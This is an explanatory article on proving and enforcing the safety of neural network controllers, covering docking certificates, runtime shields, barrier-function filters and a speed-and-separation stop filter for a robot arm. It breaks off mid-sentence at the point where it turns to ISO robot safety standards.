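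Mandal and colleagues first trained networks of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 approaches with each. All but the smallest network docked in at least 99% of runs. The share of runs that stayed safe varied erratically with network size: 11% for two layers of 8 units, 30% for two layers of 16, 5% for 32, 100% for 64 and 92% for 200. For the proof, they chose two layers of 20 units, roughly the smallest size for which their procedure finished in reasonable time. This network has about 560 weights, compared with 13,000 in each collision avoidance network.

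### A number that falls at every step

One way to prove a property of a whole flight is to give a verifier a chain of copies of the network, one per time step. But most of the networks needed at least 50 steps to dock, which makes the chain too long for current tools to verify. A certificate avoids the chain by giving each state a number, V(x), that changes in a predictable direction as the system moves.

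Control engineers have long used two kinds of certificate. A Lyapunov function shows that a system approaches its goal. Like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, it is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. A barrier function shows that a system avoids unsafe states. Its value is above a threshold in every unsafe state, and no step from below the threshold ends above it.

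Mandal and colleagues combine the two in what they call a reach-while-avoid certificate. Let x′ be the state that follows x when the policy chooses the action. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, V must meet three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ β for every starting state.
2. V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.
3. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.

Suppose the spacecraft starts in state s₀. By condition 1, V(s₀) is at most β. If s₀ is outside the goal, condition 2 applies, so V(s₁) is at most β − ε. That is still below β, so if s₁ is also outside the goal, condition 2 applies again and V(s₂) is at most β − 2ε. After any number t of steps outside the goal, V is at most β − tε. All these values are below α, and by condition 3 every unsafe state has a value of at least α, so the spacecraft has not been in an unsafe state.

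The same inequality proves that the spacecraft reaches the goal within (β − ψ)/ε steps, where ψ is the lowest possible value of V. If the spacecraft stayed outside the goal for longer, V would fall below ψ.

In a simple example, a machine moves along a line and halves its distance from zero at each step, so x′ = 0.5x. It starts at most 8 from zero, the goal is |x| ≤ 1, and every state with |x| ≥ 10 is unsafe. With V = |x|, β = 8 and α = 10, each step outside the goal lowers V by 0.5|x|, which is more than 0.5, so ε = 0.5 works. Since V is never negative, the machine reaches the goal within 8/0.5 = 16 steps. It actually needs at most three, going from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

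The time limit for the spacecraft is far looser. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to one ten-millionth, so every unit between β and ψ adds ten million steps to the limit. In the simulations, the networks closest in size docked in 50 to 59 steps on average. The proof therefore shows that the spacecraft arrives eventually, but it doesn't give a useful deadline.

The guarantee also ends on arrival, because condition 2 exempts states in the goal. A spacecraft that enters the docking area at 0.2 metres per second could drift out the other side, and the certificate does not cover what happens then. This is reasonable for docking, where a latch can take over. A warehouse robot that never finishes its work would need a pure barrier function, whose guarantee can hold indefinitely.

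### Training the certificate with the controller

Nobody knows a formula for a suitable V, so Mandal and colleagues used a second neural network for it, with two layers of 30 units. They trained it in a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the controller and the certificate together until the conditions hold, with a small margin, at every training point. Then Marabou, a successor to the verifier Reluplex, searches all the other states for a violation. Marabou can do this because each condition concerns at most one step, and the equations of motion are linear for a step of fixed length. If it finds a violation, the program adds several points near it to the training data and the learner starts again. The loop ends when Marabou finds no violation or after 12 hours.

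The guarantee depends only on the last run of the verifier, so the rewards, the choice of training points and everything else in the loop can be guesswork without weakening it. However, the loop changes the controller until a proof succeeds, so it does not certify an existing policy that someone wants to keep unchanged. If the loop fails, the controller could still be safe, because there may be no certificate for it that a network of this size can represent.

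The plain loop usually failed. Mandal and colleagues improved it by filtering, which means using ordinary code to set V to −10 in the goal and 1.2 in every unsafe state. Only the remaining states go through the network. Condition 3 then holds automatically, so training can focus on condition 2, the difficult one. They ran each version five times on each starting area. The times are averages over the successful runs.

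| Width of starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 1 of 5 runs, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5 runs, 1.4 hours |
| 4 metres | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 runs, 1.9 hours |
| 6 metres | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 runs, 1.8 hours |
| 8 metres | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 metres | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

To get beyond six metres, they joined several certificates. The first controller docks from anywhere in a small square. The second starts in a larger square and only has to reach a state where the first certificate's value, V, is at most β, at which point a switch hands over to the first controller. The spacecraft is usually moving at the handover, although the first controller's official starting states are all at rest. The first proof still covers this case because the argument above needs only V ≤ β.

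Mandal and colleagues certified the largest square in 5.7 hours, using five stages for squares 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 metres wide. That total includes only the fastest of five runs at each stage, so it applies only if all five run in parallel. If the last stage takes its average time instead, the total is 7.7 hours. Every run after the first stage succeeded.

The corners of the largest square are 15.6 metres from the target, whereas the original task started 150 metres away. The result is also five networks and a switch rather than a single policy, though this hardly matters for most purposes.

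### Other methods on the same spacecraft

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) describe four other methods they tried on the docking task. Only k-induction proved anything, and it proved less than the certificate did.

The spacecraft sometimes has to move away from the target before it can approach, so its distance to the target can't serve as a quantity that falls at every step. With k-induction, it is enough that the quantity is lower k steps later. Mandal and colleagues considered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis, with speeds of up to 0.2 metres per second along each. For every such state, they proved that after some number of steps either |x| + |y| or the corresponding sum of speeds is lower by at least a fixed amount. Marabou had to split the states into 71 regions, and the k needed ranged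 from 1 to 12. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes.

If this holds in every state, the spacecraft must at some point move closer to its target, because otherwise the sum of speeds would keep falling until it was negative, which is impossible. But the spacecraft could move closer once and then retreat. To prove arrival, Mandal and colleagues would also have to show that a spacecraft moving towards the target keeps getting closer, which they leave to future work. The result also does not cover the speed limit. And the check covered only a bounded set of positions and speeds, but the conclusion requires the property to hold in every state the spacecraft can reach.

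Even this partial proof required a different controller. The original network had two layers of 256 units, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k tested. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started 0.74 metres from the target, almost at rest, and flew steadily away for many steps before turning round. Mandal and colleagues shrank the network, rewrote the reward to favour direct approaches and trained it from 5 metres away instead of 150. From the same starting state, the new controller flew almost straight to the target.

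The three methods based on reachable sets gave no guarantee:

- Working forwards from the starting states, Mandal and colleagues could not find a sequence of reachable sets that ended inside the goal.
- Working backwards from the goal, they could not compute large enough sets of earlier states.
- In a third attempt they divided the states into cells and drew an arrow between two cells wherever some state in the first led to some state in the second. Without loops or exits, the arrows would have proved arrival. But consecutive arrows can belong to different states in the same cell, so a path through the cells need not be a possible flight. The graph had loops however finely they divided it, and every cell had a path out of the area.

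### What happens to the proof when the model is wrong

The machine on a line shows how much error a certificate tolerates. Suppose a gust or a measurement error pushes the machine by up to d at each step, so that x′ lies between 0.5x − d and 0.5x + d. Outside the goal, V still falls by more than 0.5 − d per step. If d is 0.4, V falls by at least 0.1 per step, so the machine avoids the unsafe states and reaches the goal within 80 steps. The proof holds for any disturbance below 0.5, but with a smaller ε.

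For pushes of 0.5 or more, the certificate gives no guarantee. With a constant push of 0.6, a machine at 1.2 moves to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so it stays there forever, just outside the goal. It is not in danger, since only a push above 5 can drive it to 10. Establishing that takes a separate calculation, because we can't tell from a failed certificate how bad the outcome can be.

An error in the equations can be worse than a bounded push, because its effect may grow with the state. If the real machine multiplies its position by 1.1 at each step instead of 0.5, it goes from 8 to 8.8, 9.68 and 10.65, and is unsafe after three steps. The proof about x′ = 0.5x is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this machine.

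The spacecraft proof does not account for disturbances. On a real spacecraft, burning fuel changes the mass, and sensors measure speed with some error. A thruster that delivers 1% less than the commanded thrust causes an error of 0.0008 metres per second for every second of full thrust. The only margin the proof guarantees against such errors is ε, one ten-millionth. How large an error this covers depends on how steeply V changes from one state to the next, because multiplying V by a thousand would multiply ε by a thousand too. If V rose by 1 per metre, for example, the margin would cover a position error of a tenth of a micrometre per step.

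The real slack is probably larger in most states, because Mandal and colleagues trained for a fall in V a thousand times greater than the ten-millionth they verified. That ten-millionth is a tenth of the rounding tolerance allowed in the 2025 verifier competition, so rounding errors in the verifier or the installed network might alone use it up. A developer could run the verifier again with a larger ε to measure how much error the finished controller tolerates. Better still, condition 2 could require V to fall for every next state that a stated disturbance permits. This makes a certificate harder to find, but without such an allowance I would treat the result as a proof only about the simulator.

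### Proofs for a limited number of steps

Often nobody has equations for a machine, only recordings of how it moves. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) use a neural network to predict the next state. They prove that the system stays safe for K steps by using reachable sets rather than a certificate. Training starts with a small K and raises it gradually, concentrating on starting states that break the safety limits or nearly do. Where one controller cannot cover every starting state, the method trains extra controllers for the rest and picks one at the start of each run.

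Wu and colleagues compared the result with those of six other methods for safe reinforcement learning. For each method, the table gives the average reward and the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Steps proved | Best other method | Reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping to a lane | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
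| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The verified controllers performed only slightly worse on most tasks, but in lane keeping the verified controller scored 44% lower than the best alternative. In simulation, none of ten million sampled starting states led to a violation within 500 steps on any task. This is good evidence of safety after step K, but the proof does not cover those later steps. At ten decisions a second, 50 steps last only five seconds.

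These proofs handle obstacles and a state of 12 numbers, while the docking certificate handles open space and a state of four numbers. They also depend on a less certain model. Wu and colleagues approximated the motion in each task with a network and treated that network as exact, so the proofs don't cover any difference between the network and the true motion.

### Checking a certificate during operation

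Verifying a certificate for all states in advance can take too long. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, a simple check has to cover 10¹² points, although a single flight passes near only a tiny fraction of them. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check a barrier certificate while the machine is running. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within a set time, given the limits of its thrusters. If that region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the safety boundary inside the region. If the conditions fail, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a backup controller.

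They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another in three dimensions. An ordinary verifier confirmed the two smallest certificates in 50 and 253 seconds and refuted the largest in 6 seconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 units, the verifier had produced no result after two hours, but the monitor reported violations during operation. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average to check up to 20 seconds ahead, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

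The monitor gives a weaker guarantee, which extends only as far as it looks ahead. For the largest certificate, the monitor raised warnings in 5 of 323 flights when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking only a few seconds ahead misses later problems, but looking further can interrupt flights that would have stayed safe, since a faulty certificate may still be correct along the satellite's path. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a backup controller may react too late if the satellite is already close to the boundary. Model error remains a problem too, because the monitor predicts the satellite's motion from the same kind of equations as an advance proof.

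### Repairing a certificate after the surroundings change

A new obstacle in the machine's path also invalidates a certificate. Retraining the controller and certificate from scratch is slow and may fail. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the part of the certificate near the obstacle.

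The proof uses a pure barrier function B, which is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. For some λ between 0 and 1, each step from a safe state x to the next state x′ must satisfy B(x′) ≤ λB(x). If B(x) is zero or negative, so is B(x′), which means the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. The proof does not require a goal.

When an obstacle appears, the program draws a box around it with some margin. It first tries to find a new barrier function inside the box without changing the policy. If this fails, it adjusts the policy and the function together, and as a last resort it retrains both, but only inside the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new functions are compatible wherever the machine can cross the edge of the box. Without this check, each function could be valid on its own side while a step across the edge led to an unsafe state.

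On four simulated tasks with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded it took 17.3 times as long. The repaired controllers received 16.2% less reward than the originals.

Tens of seconds is fast for a proof but far too slow when a pedestrian steps into the road. Until the repair is finished, the machine has no guarantee against the new obstacle and has to stop, keep its distance or rely on some other safeguard. Lv and colleagues intend the repair for lasting changes, such as a rockfall in a mine that a vehicle passes every day. For obstacles that come and go, they consider it more suitable to use a runtime filter, which can correct individual actions with a barrier function. Their repair also assumes known equations of motion and a perception system that reports where the obstacle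 is. If the cameras miss the rock, the program makes no repair, and the old certificate still covers only the mine without the rock.

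## A racing car: blocking unsafe actions while the policy runs

Mandal and colleagues had to change their docking controller until a proof about it succeeded. A runtime filter, like the one Yun and colleagues put on their drone, leaves the controller unchanged and replaces unsafe actions just before the machine carries them out. The proof is then about the filter, which is usually much simpler than the policy. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for a small racing car and reported no safety violations in simulation or on a real track.

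The car is a RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale research vehicle. It must stay inside the free corridor between the track edges and any obstacles, and its heading must stay within 0.40 radians (about 23 degrees) of the planned path's direction. A planner computes a path around the obstacles, and a conventional steering rule, pure pursuit, follows it. This controller contains no neural network, but the filter would work the same way with a learned policy because it checks only the steering commands. When the filter rejects a command, a backup controller steers towards the middle of the corridor using a fixed feedback formula.

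Clement and colleagues tested the car in a physics simulator with randomly placed obstacles, disturbed measurements and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. They ran each controller five times.

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Commands replaced | Smallest distance to an obstacle, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit alone | 5 of 5 | 0% | −0.07 m (overlap) |
| Backup alone | 4 of 5 | 100% | −0.04 m (overlap) |
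| Pure pursuit with filter | 0 of 5 | 58% | 0.68 m |

The filter replaced more than half of the commands on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs. On the real track, which was new to the car, Clement and colleagues show one run without obstacles, one past six obstacles, and examples of passing on the left and on the right. They don't report how many runs they made there or how often the filter intervened.

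### A game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced filters of this kind to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, and many researchers now call them shields. A program computes the shield in advance from a rule about what must never happen and a coarse model of the surroundings. The program treats the problem as a game in which the machine picks actions and the environment can respond with anything the model permits, such as a gust of wind. The machine loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of all states from which the machine can avoid losing, whatever the environment does.

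*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), explains how to compute a shield. The program starts with a list of the unsafe states. It adds every state where, whatever action the machine takes, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a state on the list. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to add. The states not on the list form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the machine inside it. The computing time is proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves.

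Consider a car that drives along a row of cells towards a wall. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and the new speed applies at once. The program removes states in two rounds:

- At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, or at speed 3 with none or one, the car hits the wall in the next step even if it brakes.
- At speed 3 with two free cells, braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells, which the program has already removed.

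A third round finds nothing more. The car therefore needs at least one free cell at speed 2 and three at speed 3.

Now suppose the car is at speed 2 with five free cells ahead. If it accelerates, it moves three cells and has two left, but it needs three to stop, so the shield blocks the action. If it holds its speed, it moves two cells and has three left, and it needs only one to stop, so the shield allows it. A filter that only checked whether the next state was a collision would have let the car accelerate, and two steps later it would have hit the wall even with the brakes fully on. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for not simply suppressing the last unsafe action.

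The shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of permitted actions, or sit after it and replace any forbidden action the policy chooses. Either way, it works both during and after training. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone alongside a second drone, which their model assumed was trying to hit the first. The shielded drone never broke the safety rule during training and learned the task much faster than an unshielded one, which eventually earned similar rewards but only after many violations.

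### The same idea for continuous motion

Real cars don't move in cells, so Clement and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which describes the winning region with a function instead of a list. Let h(x) measure how far state x violates the safety limit, with negative values where there is some margin. The value function V(x) is the largest h that the machine will encounter from now on if it always acts as well as possible. In discrete steps,

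V(x) = max( h(x), min over actions u of V(x′) )

where x′ is the next state. If there are disturbances, x′ is the worst next state they can cause. The machine can stay within the limit forever exactly when V(x) ≤ 0. In the wall example, h could be minus the number of free cells. At speed 3 with two free cells, V is 1, because even full braking takes the car one cell into the wall. At speed 2 with five free cells, V is −4, because the car can stop with four cells to spare.

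The racing car's equations are simple enough to work out part of V by hand. For every metre travelled, the car moves sideways by an amount equal to its heading error, and steering can change that error by at most 0.31 radians. A car pointing towards the edge at an angle ψ needs ψ/0.31 metres to turn parallel to it, and drifts ψ²/0.62 metres sideways while turning. At 0.40 radians, that is 1.29 metres of travel and 26 centimetres of drift. If the car has only 20 centimetres of room, it can no longer avoid leaving the corridor, although it is still within both limits. The equations don't include speed because they assume the car always goes where its wheels point, so a fast car whose tyres slip would need more room than they predict.

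For most machines there is no such formula, and the standard method computes V on a grid. The racing car has four variables (sideways error, heading error, and the room on each side), so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 100 million values. Clement and colleagues instead train a neural network with two layers of 32 units to represent V. They also fix the action to the one the backup controller would choose, so there is no minimum to compute.

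A learned V can be wrong, so a verifier has to prove that every state with V(x) ≤ 0 is within the safety limits and that the backup controller takes the car from there to a next state that also has V ≤ 0. The filter then predicts the state each proposed command would lead to. If V ≤ 0 in that state, the filter passes the command on. Otherwise, it uses the backup command. Either way, the car moves to another state with V ≤ 0, wherever the proposed command came from.

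Before the final proof, the training program searches for whole regions of states that violate the conditions and trains the network on examples from them. This took about 29 minutes for the racing car, while an earlier method that searched for individual violations found no certificate within 150 minutes. The certified region contained an average of 62% of the states from which the backup controller stayed within the limits for 100 steps. The filter does not count the other 38% as safe, although they probably are, which may be one reason it intervened so often.

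### What the zero collisions rest on

The proof assumes that the car starts inside the certified region, that the corridor never changes width, and that the equations exactly predict the car's motion under the backup controller. A race track with obstacles constantly violates the second assumption, because the corridor suddenly narrows on one side when an obstacle comes into view. The car can then be outside the certified region even if its earlier actions were all correct.

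For such cases Clement and colleagues added a brake, which the filter applies when the predicted state is outside the region or the car exceeds its operating limits. The certificate does not cover braking. The results don't show how many of the interventions were braking, and the team did not test pure pursuit with the brake alone. The backup controller on its own hit obstacles in four of five runs, so the brake may have prevented many of the collisions. Five runs are too few to rule out a high collision rate. The experiment does show that the certificate, backup and brake together work much better than either steering controller alone under the same disturbances.

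### Correcting an action by as little as possible

The racing filter either accepts a command or replaces it completely. Filters based on a control barrier function can make smaller corrections. As in the proofs with barrier functions, B(x) is at most zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The filter permits an action only if

rate of change of B ≤ −k·B

for some positive constant k. Far from danger, B is strongly negative, so the right-hand side is large and B may rise quickly. As B approaches zero, it may rise only more and more slowly, and at zero it may not rise at all. The repair method of Lv and colleagues uses a version of this condition for discrete steps.

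Suppose a car can brake at up to 5 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so with a wall d metres ahead we can use B = v²/10 − d. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 10 metres, and an acceleration of a changes B at a rate of 2a + 10. Take k = 1 per second:

- With the wall 30 metres ahead, B is −20, and the condition 2a + 10 ≤ 20 permits any acceleration up to 5 m/s².
- At 15 metres, B is −5, and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more.
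- At 10 metres, B is 0, and the car must brake as hard as it can.

If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s² when the wall is 15 metres away, the filter increases this to 2.5 m/s², but it would leave a proposal of 4 m/s² unchanged. With several motors and several obstacles, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, measured by the sum of squared differences. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

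The three kinds of filter need different information, and their costs arise in different places.

| Filter | What the designer must know | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety game | A finite set of states and every move the environment might make | In proportion to the number of states and moves, which multiplies with each added variable |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value function | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Exponentially with the number of variables on a grid; a learned V avoids the grid but needs verification |
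| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid B | Little during operation, but finding and checking B gets harder with every variable |

The designer can often leave some variables out of the shield's model. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a drone's shield doesn't need to include the drone's destination or the air temperature. They report shields for models with billions of states, but they expect real applications to need far more states. Kresse and colleagues note that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can always compute exactly which states make failure unavoidable.

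### When the machine moves differently from the model

Within the model, a filter makes safety independent of the policy's quality, because neither the safety game nor the racing proof contains any assumption about the policy. But a physical machine may not follow the model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. With the wall 15 metres away, the filter calculates that there are 5 metres to spare, but a collision is already unavoidable.

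A designer can assume the worst grip the car might ever have, but the filter will then interfere on dry roads too. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* that control barrier functions typically need either an explicit model or reliable bounds on hidden quantities such as grip. Their filter predicts the machine's next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand. While the machine runs, the filter adjusts the weights to fit the most recent motion, so its predictions reflect a change in friction without retraining.

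The filter also needs a safety margin for prediction errors, which it sets with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its basic form, with 100 past errors and a target failure rate of 2%, the method uses the second-largest error as the margin. The next error then has at most a 2% chance of exceeding the margin, provided it comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the margin as conditions change.

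They tested the filter on simulated wheeled robots with varying gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, including values outside the training range. The full check ran in 7% to 29% of steps and increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%. Combined with a safety term in training, the filter achieved a better balance between reward and violations than six other methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden quantities.

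If a safe action is available at every step and the error margins hold as intended, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most 2%. At ten decisions a second, that would permit an average of 720 such steps an hour, so the guarantee is much weaker than a proof that violations never happen. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence and recommend using the filter as one layer of protection among several.

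*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the model from data, but builds a shield that keeps the real system safe with high confidence during learning and operation. As the learned model improves, the shield restricts the policy less. According to the paper, earlier shields for learned models generally lacked guarantees based on a finite amount of data.

### Late or mistaken measurements

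A filter checks the state the sensors report. Koenighofer and colleagues stress that a shield can keep a machine out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) allows for noisy readings by shifting the policy towards actions more likely to be safe, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. This helps if the uncertainty estimates for the readings are realistic, but not if a wrong reading is assigned high confidence.

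Measurements can also be correct but out of date. At 3 m/s, a racing car travels 33 centimetres during the steering delay of 0.11 seconds, and with a heading error of 0.40 radians it moves 13 centimetres sideways. Clement and colleagues therefore applied the filter to the state they predicted for when the new command would take effect, which works only if the designer knows the delay.

The filter can cause delays because it has to run before every action. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the delay in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and picked the five best for each. On the first task, where a simulated particle moves to a target among obstacles, the five policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found that each of them acted unsafely on some inputs. In a further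 comparison, the policies collided at rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a filter and never with one. The filter changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute.

Corsi and colleagues reduced this overhead by using the shield only where the policy might fail. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't, and a verifier then tries to prove that the policy acts safely in the first group. The shield stays off in the regions proved safe. On the particle task, it ran in 29% to 45% of steps, and episodes took 13 to 21.5 times as long as without a shield. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, but it is done only once, before deployment.

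In the second task, a robot navigated without a map. The full shield multiplied the computing time per episode by 4.4 to 4.8, and the selective shield multiplied it by 1.5 to 3.6. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification for this task, so only a probabilistic guarantee covers the regions where the shield was off. The selective shield's proof also applies to only one policy, so the verification has to be repeated after any retraining.

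### When no action is completely safe

Sometimes the filter has no safe action available because the machine is already outside the winning region when the filter first has to act, for example because an obstacle has appeared too close. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the lowest risk. Kwon and colleagues' filter takes the candidate with the best safety score even when every candidate fails the check. These choices are sensible, but none is guaranteed to keep the machine safe.

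A strict model can also rule out almost everything the machine could do. Suppose the brakes of the car in the wall example fail in 1% of steps. The safety game treats a failure as a move the environment can make at every step, so a moving car might never stop, and the shield never allows the car to start. Probabilistic shields avoid this by allowing a small risk. One common version permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most ε, assuming the machine acts as safely as possible after that action.

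In another simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course in each cell. With ε = 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

But ε does not limit the total risk. Suppose a shortcut carries a 10% risk of a crash and ε is 0.10. The shield permits the shortcut because the drone could fly safely afterwards. If the drone survives, the shield permits the next shortcut for the same reason. A drone that takes four such shortcuts has a 34% chance of crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a version that compares each action's risk with that of the safest action. According to Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), it doesn't guarantee any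 level of safety either.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep risk within a permitted limit without ever blocking an acceptable policy. For example, a coin toss might send a drone into one of two valleys, each with a safe route and a fatal one, with a permitted risk of 50%. A policy that takes the fatal route in only one valley is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. When the drone heads for the fatal route, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other valley, so blocking it may interfere with an acceptable policy. To avoid ever doing that, the shield must allow the fatal route in both valleys, and then a policy that takes it in both always crashes.

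So a shield that tolerates some risk must either block some acceptable policies or let some unacceptable ones through. Heck and colleagues tested a shield that assumes the worst about everything it can't observe. It guarantees that risk stays within the limit, but it permitted the same actions as a strict shield. They then built shields from logs of earlier behaviour, adding a permission only if the total risk stayed within the limit. These kept the guarantee and permitted considerably more, but they can require very large logs. A shield of this kind that learns during operation must block a new behaviour until the next episode, because updating permissions within an episode could push the total risk over the limit.

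### Why a poor policy still matters

Every filter rests on assumptions that are sometimes wrong, so its reliability in practice depends on how often it has to intervene. Suppose one intervention in 10,000 fails because the grip is lower than the model assumes. A filter that intervenes once an hour will then fail every 10,000 hours on average, while one that intervenes once a minute will fail every 167 hours. Interventions also happen when the machine is closest to the boundary of the safe region, where small errors in the model matter most.

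Training with a filter can make this worse, because the policy gets little incentive to avoid situations that the filter handles. That would explain why Yun and colleagues' trained drone policy had no safe episodes when they removed the filter. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield can also subtract reward for risky actions, so that the policy learns to rely less on the shield.

Kresse and colleagues instead repair the policy before deployment. Their program computes which states the machine can reach. If any of these states is unsafe, it searches backwards for the latest point at which a different action would still have helped. It then changes the policy's action only in the affected part of the state space and checks the result again. They repaired controllers for three simulated tasks, including docking a spacecraft and driving a car. The method works only on policies that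 divide the states into cells and give one action per cell, and it sometimes ends without finding a repair.

A filter also can't make a bad policy useful. In the wall example, if a policy always tries to accelerate, the shield blocks it at every step and the car stays stopped in front of the wall. Stopping is safe there, but on a motorway it creates a new danger, which the shield can't account for unless its model includes the traffic behind the car. Koenighofer and colleagues explain why progress is also hard to enforce. A collision happens at a definite moment, but a drone delivery that hasn't arrived may still arrive later, so there is no clear point at which the shield should take over. The shield can at least prevent actions that make arrival impossible, such as a detour that would drain the drone's battery.

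## A robot arm among people: always keeping a safe stop available

The racing car's filter needed a certified region and a backup controller because a car at speed can't stop instantly. A robot arm on a fixed base can brake to a standstill within a fraction of a second and stay there indefinitely. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used this to build a runtime filter that stops the arm before anyone can touch it, whatever the learned policy outputs. The guarantee assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second and that sensors locate the person's joints to within a known error. Later versions also permit contact with a moving arm if the arm's energy stays below an injury limit.

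### One control cycle

The arm has six joints and is mounted on a table where a person is working. Five times a second, the policy outputs a target for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from its current position. The filter runs 250 times a second, so it checks the motion about 50 times before the next target arrives. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The filter takes the next 4 milliseconds of motion towards the policy's target.
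2. It adds a stopping motion that begins where this piece ends. The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so only its speed changes.
3. It computes the space the arm would sweep during both parts, and all the space the person could occupy by the time the arm is at rest.
4. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

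For the third step, the filter encloses each arm link and each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules touch. The person's capsules grow with time to allow for the person's movement. The arm's joints turn at up to 2 radians per second and brake at up to 10 radians per second squared, so a full stop takes about 0.23 seconds, including the time to build up the braking force. In that time, a person moving at 2 metres per second can move 45 centimetres in any direction. The whole check takes half a millisecond on average.

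### Why the guarantee never expires

Let Fₖ be the verified stop that the arm has in reserve at cycle k. The arm starts at rest, so F₀ is to stay still. Suppose that Fₖ exists. If the new check succeeds, the arm moves one piece further and the newly verified stop becomes Fₖ₊₁. If the check fails, the arm carries out the first 4 milliseconds of Fₖ, and the rest of Fₖ becomes Fₖ₊₁. Either way there is a verified stop at cycle k + 1, so by induction there is one at every cycle.

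The second case depends on an old check, which remains valid because it covered every place the person could reach before the end of the stop, whatever they did in the meantime. A new measurement can only rule out some of those places.

The certificates for spacecraft and racing cars required someone to find a function valid across a whole region of states. For the robot arm, each proof covers only a fraction of a second of motion, but that motion ends in a state that is safe for as long as the arm stays in it. As with the racing car's filter, the guarantee holds for any policy.

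### The protective distance in the robot standards

Manufacturers apply the same principle to conventional robots under the name speed and separation monitoring. It appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, integrates this specification and newly defines a function that continuously checks the robot's speed against a set limit. Under speed and separation monitoring, with constant speeds, the robot has to keep at least this distance from the person:

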